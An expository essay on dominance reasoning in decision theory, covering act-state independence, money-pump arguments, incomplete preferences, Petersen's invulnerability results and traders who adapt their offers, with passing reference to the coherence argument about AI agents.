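# Dominance reasoning when another agent chooses the options

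## Dominance, menus and who writes them

Dominance reasoning is a way of choosing under uncertainty without using probabilities. An agent compares two options case by case, and if one is at least as good in every case and better in some, the agent rejects the other. Decision theory, which studies the choices of a single agent, and game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices, both use this rule, and few people in either field dispute it. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) gives the example of an economist who can predict that a rational customer will reject a dominated insurance plan, even without knowing the customer's attitude to risk.

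The usual defence of the dominance rule takes the options as given, but in practice another agent has often chosen them. An insurer decides which plans to sell after studying which ones people buy. A mugger who demands money or a life also sets the victim's options, with a fairly good idea of which one the victim will take. In such cases the options an agent faces may depend on how it chooses, which makes it less obvious what the agent should compare.

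### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of options, states and outcomes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates with a person planning a long walk. The walker's options, also called acts, are to take an umbrella or leave it at home. The states are ways the world might be that the walker can't control, in this case rain or no rain. An option and a state together determine an outcome, such as ending up dry but encumbered.

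An agent's menu is the set of options open to it at a given moment, and the agent who picks from the menu is the chooser. If another agent with its own aims decides what is on the menu, that agent is the menu-setter. The weather and a vending machine are not menu-setters because they have no aims, but the company that stocks the machine may be one.

A simple restaurant example can illustrate dominance. *Decision Theory FAQ*, a 2013 guide from an online forum, borrows the case of Jane from a textbook by Martin Peterson. Jane is at a new restaurant and knows nothing about the chef. Monkfish is superb if the chef is good and terrible if not, while almost anyone can cook an edible hamburger. The fish cakes option below is invented, as are the numbers, which measure how much Jane values each outcome.

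| | Good chef | Bad chef |
|---|---|---|
| Monkfish | 10 | 1 |
| Hamburger | 5 | 5 |
| Fish cakes | 5 | 2 |
| No main course | 0 | 0 |

The hamburger is better than no main course in both columns, so it *strictly* dominates having no main course. It only *weakly* dominates the fish cakes, because it is just as good if the chef is good and better if the chef is bad. *Statewise dominance* covers both cases, since it requires only that one option be at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one. An option is *undominated* if no available alternative dominates it. Only the monkfish and the hamburger are undominated here, and to choose between them Jane needs to judge how likely the chef is to be good. If she goes by average value, she should order the monkfish when she puts that chance above four in nine.

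A mixture of options can dominate an option that no single alternative dominates. Suppose the kitchen adds a fish pie worth 7 from a good chef and 2 from a bad one. Neither the monkfish nor the hamburger dominates it. But if Jane tosses a coin between those two dishes, she can expect 7.5 with a good chef and 3 with a bad one, which beats the pie in both cases. Cheng and Börgers count such mixtures as possible dominators. They find that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, an option that no other option or mixture strictly dominates is the best choice for at least one set of beliefs the chooser might hold. Someone who knows nothing about the chooser's beliefs can therefore safely rule out only the strictly dominated options. However, their model assumes that the situation is fixed before the agent chooses and that the choice does not change it.

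### When the state depends on the choice

The philosopher James Joyce (1999), in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, has a case in which the situation does not stay put. A driver has just parked when a man comes up and offers to "protect" the car for $10. Drivers who refuse come back to find the windshield smashed, and a new one costs $400. Drivers who pay find the car as they left it. In dollars, the driver's table looks like this:

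| | Windshield smashed | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

Refusing is $10 better in each column, so by strict dominance the driver should refuse. Yet drivers who refuse lose $400, while drivers who pay lose $10. Only two of the table's four cells ever occur, the bottom left and the top right. These are in different columns, and the dominance argument relies only on comparisons within a column.

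The missing condition is *act-state independence*: which state obtains must not depend on what the chooser does. The reason lies in how averages work. The expected utility of an option is the value of its outcome in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. If the weights are the same for options A and B, then

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(s) × [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

where P(s) is the probability of state s and u(A, s) is the value of choosing A in that state. When A strictly dominates B, every bracket is positive and the sum has to be positive too, whatever the probabilities are. That is why the rule can do without them. If the probabilities shift with the choice, there is no longer one P(s) to put in front of the bracket, and the argument stops there. For the driver, refusing saves $10 within whichever column comes up, but it also moves the car from the intact column to the smashed one,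 which costs $400. Dominance reasoning counts the $10 and leaves out the $400.

Paying can be the better choice even if refusing raises the risk of a smashed windshield only slightly. Let q be the chance of a smashed windshield after refusing and r the chance after paying. Refusing costs 400q dollars on average and paying costs 10 + 400r, so paying is cheaper on average whenever q − r is greater than 1/40. A driver who thinks that refusing raises the risk by three percentage points therefore has reason to pay, at least if the driver cares only about money.

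The same mistake can occur without an extortionist. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* borrows Paul Weirich's example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. Titelbaum finds a similar mistake in Shakespeare's Henry V, who argues before battle that it is better to have fewer men whether they are going to live or die. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* describes a party guest who likes to drink and has to drive home. Drinking is one unit better for the guest whether or not there is an accident, but it makes an accident more likely.

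In another example, which Titelbaum takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the probabilities depend on the agent's choice through another agent's response. A nation is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons and knows its rival will make the same choice. Disarming is better in war (−50 against −100) and in peace (50 against 0), so disarming dominates. But a believer in deterrence may put the chance of war at 10% if both sides arm and 80% if neither does. On those figures, arming has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30.

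It matters whether the dependence comes from another agent. George Tsebelis's *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989) contrasts a person deciding whether to go out when it may rain with a driver deciding whether to break traffic laws when police may be about. Decision theory suits the first case. But police react to what drivers do, and Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for analysing them as if they were weather. The outcome of an exam or of driving on a wet road also depends on what people do, but not on whether anyone has worked out how they decide. A rival government or a man who sells protection can study how the chooser decides and act accordingly.

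A defender of dominance can fairly reply that the driver's table has the wrong columns. Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility entails the dominance rule, required independent acts and states from the start, as Titelbaum notes. So let the states be the man's habits, on the assumption that he had them before the driver arrived:

| | Smashes only if refused | Never smashes | Smashes either way |
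|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −10 | −10 | −410 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 | −400 |

Now neither option dominates the other, so the dominance rule gives no advice. The driver should pay, because everything the driver has heard points to the left-hand column. This seems the right way to treat a single evening, but it requires the driver to find columns that the choice doesn't affect, and Jeffrey doubted that agents always can. His doubt has some force when someone else sets the menu, because that man's habits may be a response to how drivers choose.

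Decision theorists also disagree about what independence means. On Jeffrey's evidential view, a state is independent of an act if supposing the act does not change the agent's confidence in the state. Causal decision theorists such as Joyce require that the act have no influence on the state. Refusing the man's offer fails both tests, because it is evidence that the windshield will be smashed and also causes the smashing. The tests give different results in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. The choice is evidence of what the predictor did but cannot influence it.

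Dominance can also be defined by probabilities instead of states. An option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. A bet that pays $10 on heads stochastically dominates one that pays $9 on tails of the same fair coin, but it does not dominate it statewise, because the second bet pays more on tails. When acts and states are independent, statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance. In the parked-car case, refusing dominates statewise in the original table, but paying dominates stochastically, because paying means a sure loss of $10 and refusing means a sure loss of $400.

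### Options, plans and policies

So far we have compared *options* on one menu, taking the menu as given, to see which row of the table is better.

An agent can also compare *plans*, which are whole courses of action through a series of menus that it knows in advance. Comparing plans can give a different result from comparing the options on each menu, even when nobody else is involved. Titelbaum says that on any given weeknight he would prefer to do something other than wash the dishes, but by the end of the week the kitchen is disgusting and he would rather have given up one of those evenings. Each night he chose the better option on that night's menu, but together his choices made a worse plan than another he could have followed. Money pumps have the same structure. They are series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off than it had to be. Early decision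 theorists thought that any sequence of choices could be reduced to a single choice among plans, but according to the Encyclopedia.com entry, this view now has few adherents.

A plan is a series of choices from menus that already exist, while a *policy* specifies what the agent would choose from every menu it might face, including menus that never appear. The difference matters when a menu-setter knows or can guess the policy, because the policy then helps determine which menus appear. To compare policies, the agent has to work out how the menu-setter would respond to each one and what outcome would result.

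In Joyce's story, the man approaches everyone and smashes the windshield of anyone who refuses to pay, so a policy of paying costs $10 and a policy of refusing costs $400. Comparing policies therefore favours paying, while comparing options with the original columns favours refusing. Better columns remove this conflict, so it might seem to result only from choosing the columns carelessly.

A small change to the story produces a conflict that choosing better columns does not remove. Suppose the man works the same street every evening and knows the regulars. Smashing a windshield takes some effort and risks arrest, so he does not bother with drivers who he knows will never pay. A driver known to refuse parks for free, while a driver known to pay loses $10 an evening, so refusing is the better policy. But if the man misjudges a driver with this policy one night and makes the offer, and will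 certainly smash the windshield on a refusal, then paying is the better option on the driver's menu by $390. Both calculations are correct, but the comparison of options takes the offer as given, while the comparison of policies includes whether there will be an offer at all.

Refusing is the better policy in the second story only because the man can tell the two kinds of driver apart and finds it worthwhile to leave the refusers alone. If he can't tell them apart and smashes every refuser's windshield, the driver who refuses on principle loses $400, as before. Dominance can also be applied to policies, with the menu-setter's possible responses as the states. But if a driver doesn't know which of the two men is on the street, neither policy dominates, because paying is better against one man and refusing is better against the other.

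A dominance argument may be sound for the options on a menu but fail for the policy that led to that menu, and the reverse can also happen. When someone else writes the menu, should the chooser rely on the comparison between options, the one between policies, or neither?

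## What avoiding dominated plans requires of an agent on its own

Suppose first that nobody adapts the offers to the chooser. The menus come in a fixed order and the chooser knows them all in advance, so it can compare whole plans and reject the dominated ones. A well-known argument about artificial intelligence holds that even in this case, only an agent that maximises expected utility can be sure of avoiding dominated plans. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to spread this line of thought, now called the coherence argument.

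The argument has two premises. One is that an agent whose preferences do not fit any utility function is liable to follow a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. The other is that a sufficiently capable agent will not do so. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies the first premise. He points out that the theorem people usually cite for it, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, does not mention dominated plans at all. It establishes that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

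| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good | Having no view on an apple against an orange, even if one of them gets slightly better |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both options does not change which one the agent prefers | Preferring a sure $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million |
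| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else | Refusing any risk of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar |

Showing that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off requires a further argument, usually a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tries to construct one against each kind of violation.

### How the pumps work

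Gustafsson opens with a professor choosing between a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A because it pays so much more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, first to C, then to B, then back to A, so she ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

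A professor who knew all three offers could escape by thinking ahead. She would see that once she held B, she would pay to get A back. She prefers C to that result, so she would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he offers her B for A, and if she refuses again, he offers her C for A. She would accept C at the last offer. She would therefore accept B at the second, because refusing it would lead to C. So refusing to pay leads to B, and she prefers A minus the small payment to B. She pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by turning down every offer.

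The same method works against the person in the table who breaks independence. Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her a 2/3 chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million. If she reaches the toss, a dealer will offer her a sure $1 million in its place, and she knows she would accept. Unless she stops the dealer, her ticket amounts to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the original gamble, so she pays him a small fee to stay away. In every state, she ends up worse off by the fee than if she had paid nothing and refused his later offer.

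Continuity is the one axiom for which Gustafsson finds no true money pump. Someone who will not accept any risk of death for a candy bar will also pay a fixed sum to remove even the smallest such risk. A seller can collect that sum while providing almost nothing in return. But the buyer gets a slightly lower chance of dying, so there is no certain loss. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument" and needs an extra principle to show that the buyer is irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes deliberately giving up continuity in AI systems, so that an instruction to shut down takes priority over every other task, whatever those tasks are worth.

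Completeness matters more than the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the full version of independence, and continuity all assume it. If an agent can lack a preference between two options without following dominated plans, most of the case for expected utility fails along with completeness.

### Two pumps for an agent that does not rank its options

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who is choosing between bowling and a picnic and prefers neither. Then the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. The person prefers the picnic at the old fare (A+) to the picnic at the new fare (A), but still has no preference between bowling (B) and the picnic at either fare. This differs from indifference, since someone who found A+ and B exactly equal would prefer B to A.

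In the *single-souring pump*, the agent starts with A+. A trader offers to swap it for B and, if the agent accepts, to swap B for A. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both. It then has A when it could have kept A+. Unlike the professor, the agent could have refused either swap without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and notes that it makes a poor business plan, because the trader may end up exchanging B for A+.

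The *single-sweetening pump* is the reverse case. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the trader offers to swap B for A+. An agent that turns down the first swap keeps A, although accepting both swaps would have given it A+.

John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, once suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid dominated plans by trading only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. This rule works in the souring pump, where the agent keeps A+. It fails in the sweetening pump because the agent does not strictly prefer B to A, so it refuses the first swap and never gets to A+.

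Thornley instead proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the souring pump, an agent that has given up A+ for B will then refuse A. It ends with A+ or B, neither of which is worse than any other option it could have had. In the sweetening pump, the agent also needs foresight. If it sees that two swaps lead to A+, it will not settle for A, so it makes the first swap and ends with B or A+.

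Thornley's rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent has to take Z, even though Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. But an agent with foresight would not have given up X for a menu of worse options.

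Gustafsson considers a rule much like this one and rejects it. On his view, only the outcomes still within reach should guide a choice. Once A+ is gone it is a sunk cost, and an agent that does not rank B against A has no reason to refuse A. If he is right, the agent can't count on itself to refuse, and a trader can make use of that. Suppose the agent holds the picnic, and a ten- or twenty-cent change does not make it rank the picnic against bowling. The trader makes up to four offers, each one only if the agent has refused those before it:

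1. Pay ten cents to end the dealing and keep the picnic.
2. Pay twenty cents to end it and keep the picnic.
3. Swap the picnic for bowling.
4. Swap the picnic for bowling with a ten-cent surcharge.

The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer. It therefore takes bowling at the third, because refusing could leave it with bowling at a higher price and could not get it anything it likes better. The second offer is then a choice between bowling and the picnic less twenty cents, which the agent does not rank. So refusing the first offer might cost it twenty cents instead of ten, and again could not get it anything it likes better. It therefore pays the ten cents, although it could have kept the picnic for nothing.

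Thornley's rule blocks this pump. An agent that has refused bowling at the third offer will not accept bowling with a surcharge at the fourth, so it can safely refuse every offer. The dispute is therefore about whether options the agent has turned down may still count in its later choices. Gustafsson is right that the agent's present preferences don't require it to refuse the surcharge. But they don't require it to accept either, and a habit of refusing in such cases protects the agent without making it worse off by its own standards. That is enough for Thornley's purpose, because the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable agents will do, whereas Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and a capable agent has good reason to adopt the habit.

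### Petersen's rule and what it guarantees

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each menu the agent goes through the following steps:

1. List every plan that is still available.
2. Remove any plan that is worse than another on the list, and then any plan the agent finds exactly as good as one it has removed.
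3. Among the plans that remain, discard those that were already unacceptable at an earlier menu, if others remain that were not.
4. Follow any plan that is left.

In the souring pump, the agent starts with three plans, which lead to A+, B and A. Step 2 removes the plan that leads to A because it is worse than the one that leads to A+. Suppose the agent picks the plan that leads to B and makes the first swap. At the second menu only B and A are left, and both survive step 2 because the agent does not rank them. Step 3 then removes A because A was unacceptable at the start and B was acceptable. Since step 3 only chooses among plans that are acceptable now, the agent never has to act against its current preferences.

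Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no series of offers can force it into a sure loss. An agent is *opportunistic* if it also never drifts into a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to do otherwise. The proofs assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, which excludes the professor. What they establish depends on how the agent deals with its own future:

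| Chooser | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Looks only at the current menu | With step 2 alone and no uncertainty, it is unexploitable, but it can still drift into a loss |
| Naive | Picks an acceptable plan at each menu without asking whether it will stick to it | With the full rule, it is opportunistic under certainty, and also under uncertainty if the chance of an event does not depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
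| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and works backwards | Step 2 alone is not enough to make it opportunistic; the full rule is, even if the chance of an event depends on its plans |
| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and carries it out | It avoids dominated plans by construction, but may have to act against its preferences later |

The result for sophisticated choosers applies most widely, since it covers some cases in which a predictor reacts to what the agent plans to do. In those cases, however, the guarantee is limited to plans that the agent can expect itself to carry out, and there may be a better plan that it would abandon halfway.

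### A contract to fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. He and David Lorell now argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would do better to complete them. In their example, they order pizza together, and each can veto a change of topping. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and do not rank anchovy against either.

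Suppose that on half of all evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agree in advance to waive both vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which both prefer. When one offer is more common than the other, they can use a lottery to decide when a veto applies, so that the total amount of anchovy stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit to filling them, and will keep doing so until its preferences fit a utility function.

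Thornley replies that the contract only helps an agent that trades without looking ahead. An agent that knows the whole series of offers and follows his rule already swaps A for B when A+ is coming, so it has nothing to gain by signing. An agent that doesn't know about A+ will not notice what it has missed, and so feels no pressure to change. That leaves the case of a far-sighted designer who builds a short-sighted agent. Even there, the designer has to think some pumps more likely than others. Suppose the agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time picking B would have led on to A+, and half the time picking A would have led on to B+, an improved version of B. The chance that the agent misses an improvement is then

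0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so committing the agent to A or to B does not help. If the chances are 60% and 40% instead, a commitment to B lowers the risk to 40%, but giving the agent foresight would remove it altogether.

This seems a good answer for an agent that knows its future menus, although Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley also concedes that an agent with a preference gap between two options has no reason to fill it but no clear reason to keep it either, so it might let someone else fill it. Petersen proves limits on how far the agent's choices can come to look like those of an agent with complete preferences as new offers arrive.

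### What counts as dominated when chance is involved

In the pizza case, statewise dominance does not favour the agreement to waive the vetoes. Waiving them replaces mushroom with anchovy on a mushroom evening and anchovy with pepperoni on an anchovy evening, and the pair do not rank the two toppings in either case. Stochastic dominance does favour the agreement, because the chance of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni replaces mushroom. If preferences are complete and states are independent, a stochastically dominated plan is worse in at least one state, but this need not be so if preferences are incomplete.

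One of Thornley's critics wants a broader definition of dominance. Suppose an agent can either keep A or swap it for B, with a 50% chance of then being able to swap B for A+. Swapping whenever possible leads to A+ in one state, which is better than A, and to B in the other, which is not worse than A. The critic therefore counts keeping A as dominated. Thornley disagrees. Someone who can't decide between careers as an accountant and a musician does not have to prefer a gamble that will probably make them a musician just because it carries a small chance of accountancy with an extra dollar of salary.

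Thornley also argues that the broader definition leads in a circle, which is easiest to see with a coin toss and the picnic again. Suppose that changes of ten cents either way still leave the agent without a ranking of bowling against the picnic:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Bowling | Bowling |
| First gamble | Bowling less 10 cents | Picnic plus 10 cents |
| Picnic | Picnic | Picnic |
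| Second gamble | Picnic less 10 cents | Bowling plus 10 cents |

Each row is better than the one below it in one column and unranked against it in the other, and the bottom row compares with the top row in the same way. An agent that treated this as dominance would have to prefer each row to the one below it and the bottom row to the top one, so it would have the same problem as the professor.

Bales and colleagues find the broader definition appealing. They think an agent should obviously choose an option that yields A+ in both states over one that yields A in the first state and B in the second. But they defend only a weaker principle, which permits any option that is no worse than any alternative in any state. The circle in the table is a good reason to defend nothing stronger. Even the weaker principle has a drawback, since it permits John and David to keep their vetoes and go on eating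 mushroom.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds a deeper conflict. His Negative Dominance axiom requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another also prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The axiom sounds hard to deny, because the agent will end up with an outcome, not a lottery. Suppose someone likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. One trade would gain her four apples and lose her two oranges, another would gain her four oranges and lose her two apples, and she ranks neither against keeping what she has. By Negative Dominance, she can't prefer a fair coin toss between these trades to keeping what she has, even though the toss gains her one apple and one orange on average.

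She could drop the habit of going by averages across different goods, but Lederman shows that a weaker assumption leads to the same trouble. Let her go by averages only when a single kind of fruit is at stake, and let her accept independence, so that she can replace part of a lottery with something equally good without changing its value. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A lottery with equal chances of gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges is exactly as good to her as nothing.
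2. Add four oranges to the outcome in which she loses apples, and four apples to the one in which she loses oranges. The lottery is now better than nothing.
3. Two of its outcomes now include a gain of four oranges, one with no change in apples and one with a loss of four. An even chance of these is as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The other two outcomes combine in the same way into gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
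4. So she prefers the coin toss between the two trades to nothing, which Negative Dominance forbids.

Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, gives up independence and shows that the resulting theory is consistent. Petersen's results under uncertainty keep independence and give up Negative Dominance, because they describe the agent by a set of utility functions and rank lotteries by their average utility. All the functions in such a set can favour the coin toss even though they disagree about each of the trades. Whether an agent that turns down the toss has followed a dominated plan therefore depends on which principle one accepts, and the requirement to avoid dominated plans can't settle which one to accept.

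### How much remains open

For agents with complete preferences, the link that Cheng and Börgers draw between mixtures and beliefs shows exactly what avoiding strict dominance requires. Some mixture strictly dominates an option exactly when no belief makes that option best, a theorem that *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) traces to Abraham Wald in 1949 and David Pearce in 1984. The fish pie from the restaurant example is strictly dominated, so no belief makes it best. To beat the hamburger, it needs a chance of at least 60% that the chef is good, and to beat the monkfish, it needs a chance of at most 25%. If the pie were worth 4 instead of 2 from a bad chef, no mixture would dominate it, and it would be the best order for anyone who put the chance of a good chef between 1/3 and 1/2.

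One direction of the theorem is easy, since a mixture that does better in every state does better under every belief. For the other direction, suppose that option a is never best. Then for every belief q there is some mixture m with a higher expected value. The theorem requires a single m that does better under all beliefs at once. Imagine a game in which nature picks q to make a look as good as possible and the agent picks m to beat it. Let D(m, q) be the expected advantage of m over a. In a zero-sum game like this one, with finitely many options and states, it makes no difference who moves first:

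min over q of max over m of D(m, q) = max over m of min over q of D(m, q)

The left side is positive because a is never best, so the right side is positive too. Some mixture therefore beats a under every belief, including those that assign probability 1 to a single state, so it strictly dominates a. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) gives the counterpart for weak dominance: no belief makes an option the only best choice if and only if a mixture of the other options weakly dominates it.

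These results apply to whole plans as well as to single options. They don't vindicate the coherence argument, because the values in the table already presuppose complete preferences, so the theorem can't show that an agent needs them. The theorem also places no limit on which belief makes a plan best. Suppose Jane has to order in advance at ten restaurants with ten unrelated chefs, choosing monkfish or hamburger at each. She has 1,024 possible plans. Each is the best plan in the state where the good chefs are exactly those from whom she has ordered monkfish, so none is dominated.

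The AI safety researchers Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni conclude that avoiding dominated strategies leaves a very wide range of policies open. An agent that avoids them may behave as if it held a certain belief, but it need not actually think anything similar or calculate expected utilities. It could also work with a range of probabilities, use Petersen's rule to discard unacceptable plans, and choose among the rest on other grounds, such as caution or moral principle. Clifton and DiGiovanni think an agent needs principles that do not rest on performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, to narrow the choice further. Avoiding sure losses also does not protect an agent from a trader who knows the stock market better, as the Global Priorities Institute notes in its summary of Adam Bales's work on exploitation.

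## A counterpart who chooses the next offer

In the pumps described so far, the agent could study all the offers before answering the first one. A trader can instead wait for each answer before choosing the next offer. This changes what the agent can achieve by looking ahead, even if the trader announces exactly how he will respond.

### A trader who repeats his offer

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz used to think that foresight would protect even an agent whose preferences run in a circle, but he gives up that view in *Money Pump with Foresight*. Foresight let the professor escape the standard pump because a refusal would have ended the trading. Rabinowicz changes one detail so that the trader repeats an offer if the agent refuses it.

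Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, retells the case with ice cream. Jones prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of vanilla. Mr Whippee announces that he will make exactly three offers, each time proposing the flavour she prefers to the one she holds. The swap from vanilla to strawberry costs a small fee, and the other swaps are free. Jones works backwards:

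1. At the third offer she will accept whatever she holds, because she likes the new flavour better and nothing comes after it.
2. At the second offer, accepting therefore means two more swaps and refusing means one. If she holds strawberry, two swaps bring vanilla and one brings chocolate, so she accepts. If she still holds vanilla, two swaps bring chocolate and one brings strawberry, so she accepts again.
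3. At the first offer, accepting means three swaps and refusing means two. Three swaps bring vanilla less the fee, and two bring chocolate less the fee. She prefers the vanilla, so she accepts.

Jones ends up with vanilla and without the fee, although Mr Whippee hid nothing from her. Refusing once would only have left her one step further back on the circle. Rabinowicz proves the same result for any number of goods and any number of rounds.

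Jones would keep her vanilla and her money if she refused all three offers. A resolute agent, who picks a plan and carries it out, can do this. But at the last offer, Jones would have to turn down a flavour she prefers, even though refusing no longer gains her anything. Rabinowicz thinks rationality doesn't require this, because rationality applies to each action separately. A resolute agent also needs a plan to stick to, and if Jones can't say which flavour is worth choosing when all three are in front of her, she has no basis for picking a plan.

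Dougherty is not satisfied with working backwards, because in step 2 Jones has to trust her own judgement in a situation she could reach only by mistakenly refusing the first offer. He therefore builds a version that relies on dominance. Jones now starts with a pint of each flavour, she gets every offer regardless of her earlier answers, and her ranking of the flavours does not depend on what else she has. Accepting the first offer gives her strawberry in place of vanilla, whatever she does about the other two, so accepting dominates refusing. The same reasoning applies to the second and third offers. If she accepts all three, she ends up with a pint of each flavour, just as she would if she had refused them all, but she has paid the fee.

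The states in these three arguments are Jones's own answers to the other offers, so the arguments work only if those answers are independent of her answer to the current offer. If accepting the first offer would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare accepting everything with refusing everything. Dougherty notes that independence holds if her choices don't change her preferences and she bases each choice only on those preferences. A habit of saying no to Mr Whippee would save her the fee because it breaks the second condition.

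### Two traders with the same first offer

Jones's preferences form a circle. An agent with a gap in its preferences faces a different difficulty, because it may not know what kind of trader it has met. Suppose it holds A, the picnic at the higher tram fare, and a trader offers B, bowling. The agent does not rank the two. One kind of trader rewards customers who accept, and follows up by offering A+, the picnic at the lower fare. Another kind haggles, and offers B+, bowling at ten cents off, to customers who refuse. Neither makes any other offer. If the agent takes every improvement that comes its way, it ends up with the following:

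| | Trader rewards acceptance | Trader haggles |
|---|---|---|
| Accept B | A+ | B |
| Refuse B | A | B+ |

Accepting is better against the first trader and refusing is better against the second, so neither answer dominates the other. The columns are drawn correctly, since each trader settled on his habits before the agent answered. Adding columns for other traders would not change the result, because an answer that does worse in any column cannot dominate.

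Complete preferences would not remove the problem. A customer who strictly prefers bowling to the picnic should still refuse B from a haggler who will respond by offering B+, but should accept B from a trader who is about to leave. Dominance requires a customer to accept a preferred swap only if it is the last offer or if later offers do not depend on the customer's answer.

Some protection remains even if the agent knows nothing about the trader. If it follows Thornley's rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down, including the one it is turning down at that moment, it never ends up with anything worse than something it has held or been offered. When what it holds is no worse than anything it has held or been offered so far, only a better offer could change that, and the agent can accept that offer. By transitivity, the new option is also no worse than any of the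 earlier ones.

This also limits what a persistent trader can charge. The agent might swap the picnic for bowling minus one cent, but it will not then swap back to the picnic minus two cents. The trader can collect at most one fee for each new kind of good that the agent does not rank against the others, while an agent with no memory might keep paying. But the protection covers only offers that someone actually makes. An agent that refuses the first trader in the table keeps A and never hears about A+.

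### Steering an agent by what it has refused

A trader can use an agent's memory of what it has turned down to influence its later choices. Suppose the owner of the bowling alley knows that a tram company will soon offer the agent a picnic at the higher fare (A). An agent with no history might choose either A or bowling (B). The owner therefore first offers a choice between B and the picnic at the lower fare (A+), covering the difference. If the agent takes B, it will later refuse A, just as it would if it preferred bowling.

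The agent might take A+ instead, but the owner can then offer B again, and Thornley's rule does not forbid accepting it. If the agent tosses a coin each time, it has a 97% chance of ending up bowling within five tries. Always sticking with its first pick would prevent this, but the rule does not require that.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains several results on how far this process can go. Petersen considers an agent that is unaware of later offers, which means that it gives them no probability at all and believes its choices are over when they are not. When another offer turns up, the agent applies an extended version of Petersen's rule and avoids anything worse than an option it knows it could have had. The results concern cases without chance events:

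- If the later offers bring nothing new, the agent stays free to end up with any outcome that was acceptable at the start.
- If new options appear, the agent can still choose freely among options that it does not rank against each other, as long as none of them is worse than any other option it knows of.
- Sort all the options into classes, so that the agent ranks everything within a class and nothing across classes. However many offers arrive, there are at least as many options among which its choice stays free as there are classes.

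With five tram fares and three bowling prices, there are two classes and 15 ways to pair a picnic with a game of bowling. The last result's guarantee covers only the pair made up of the cheapest picnic and the cheapest bowling. In each of the other 14 pairs, at least one option has a better version, and an agent that has turned down the better version will refuse the worse one. Petersen's results therefore show that a trader can never close every gap in the agent's preferences, but they don't rule out closing a particular gap if the trader can offer something better first.

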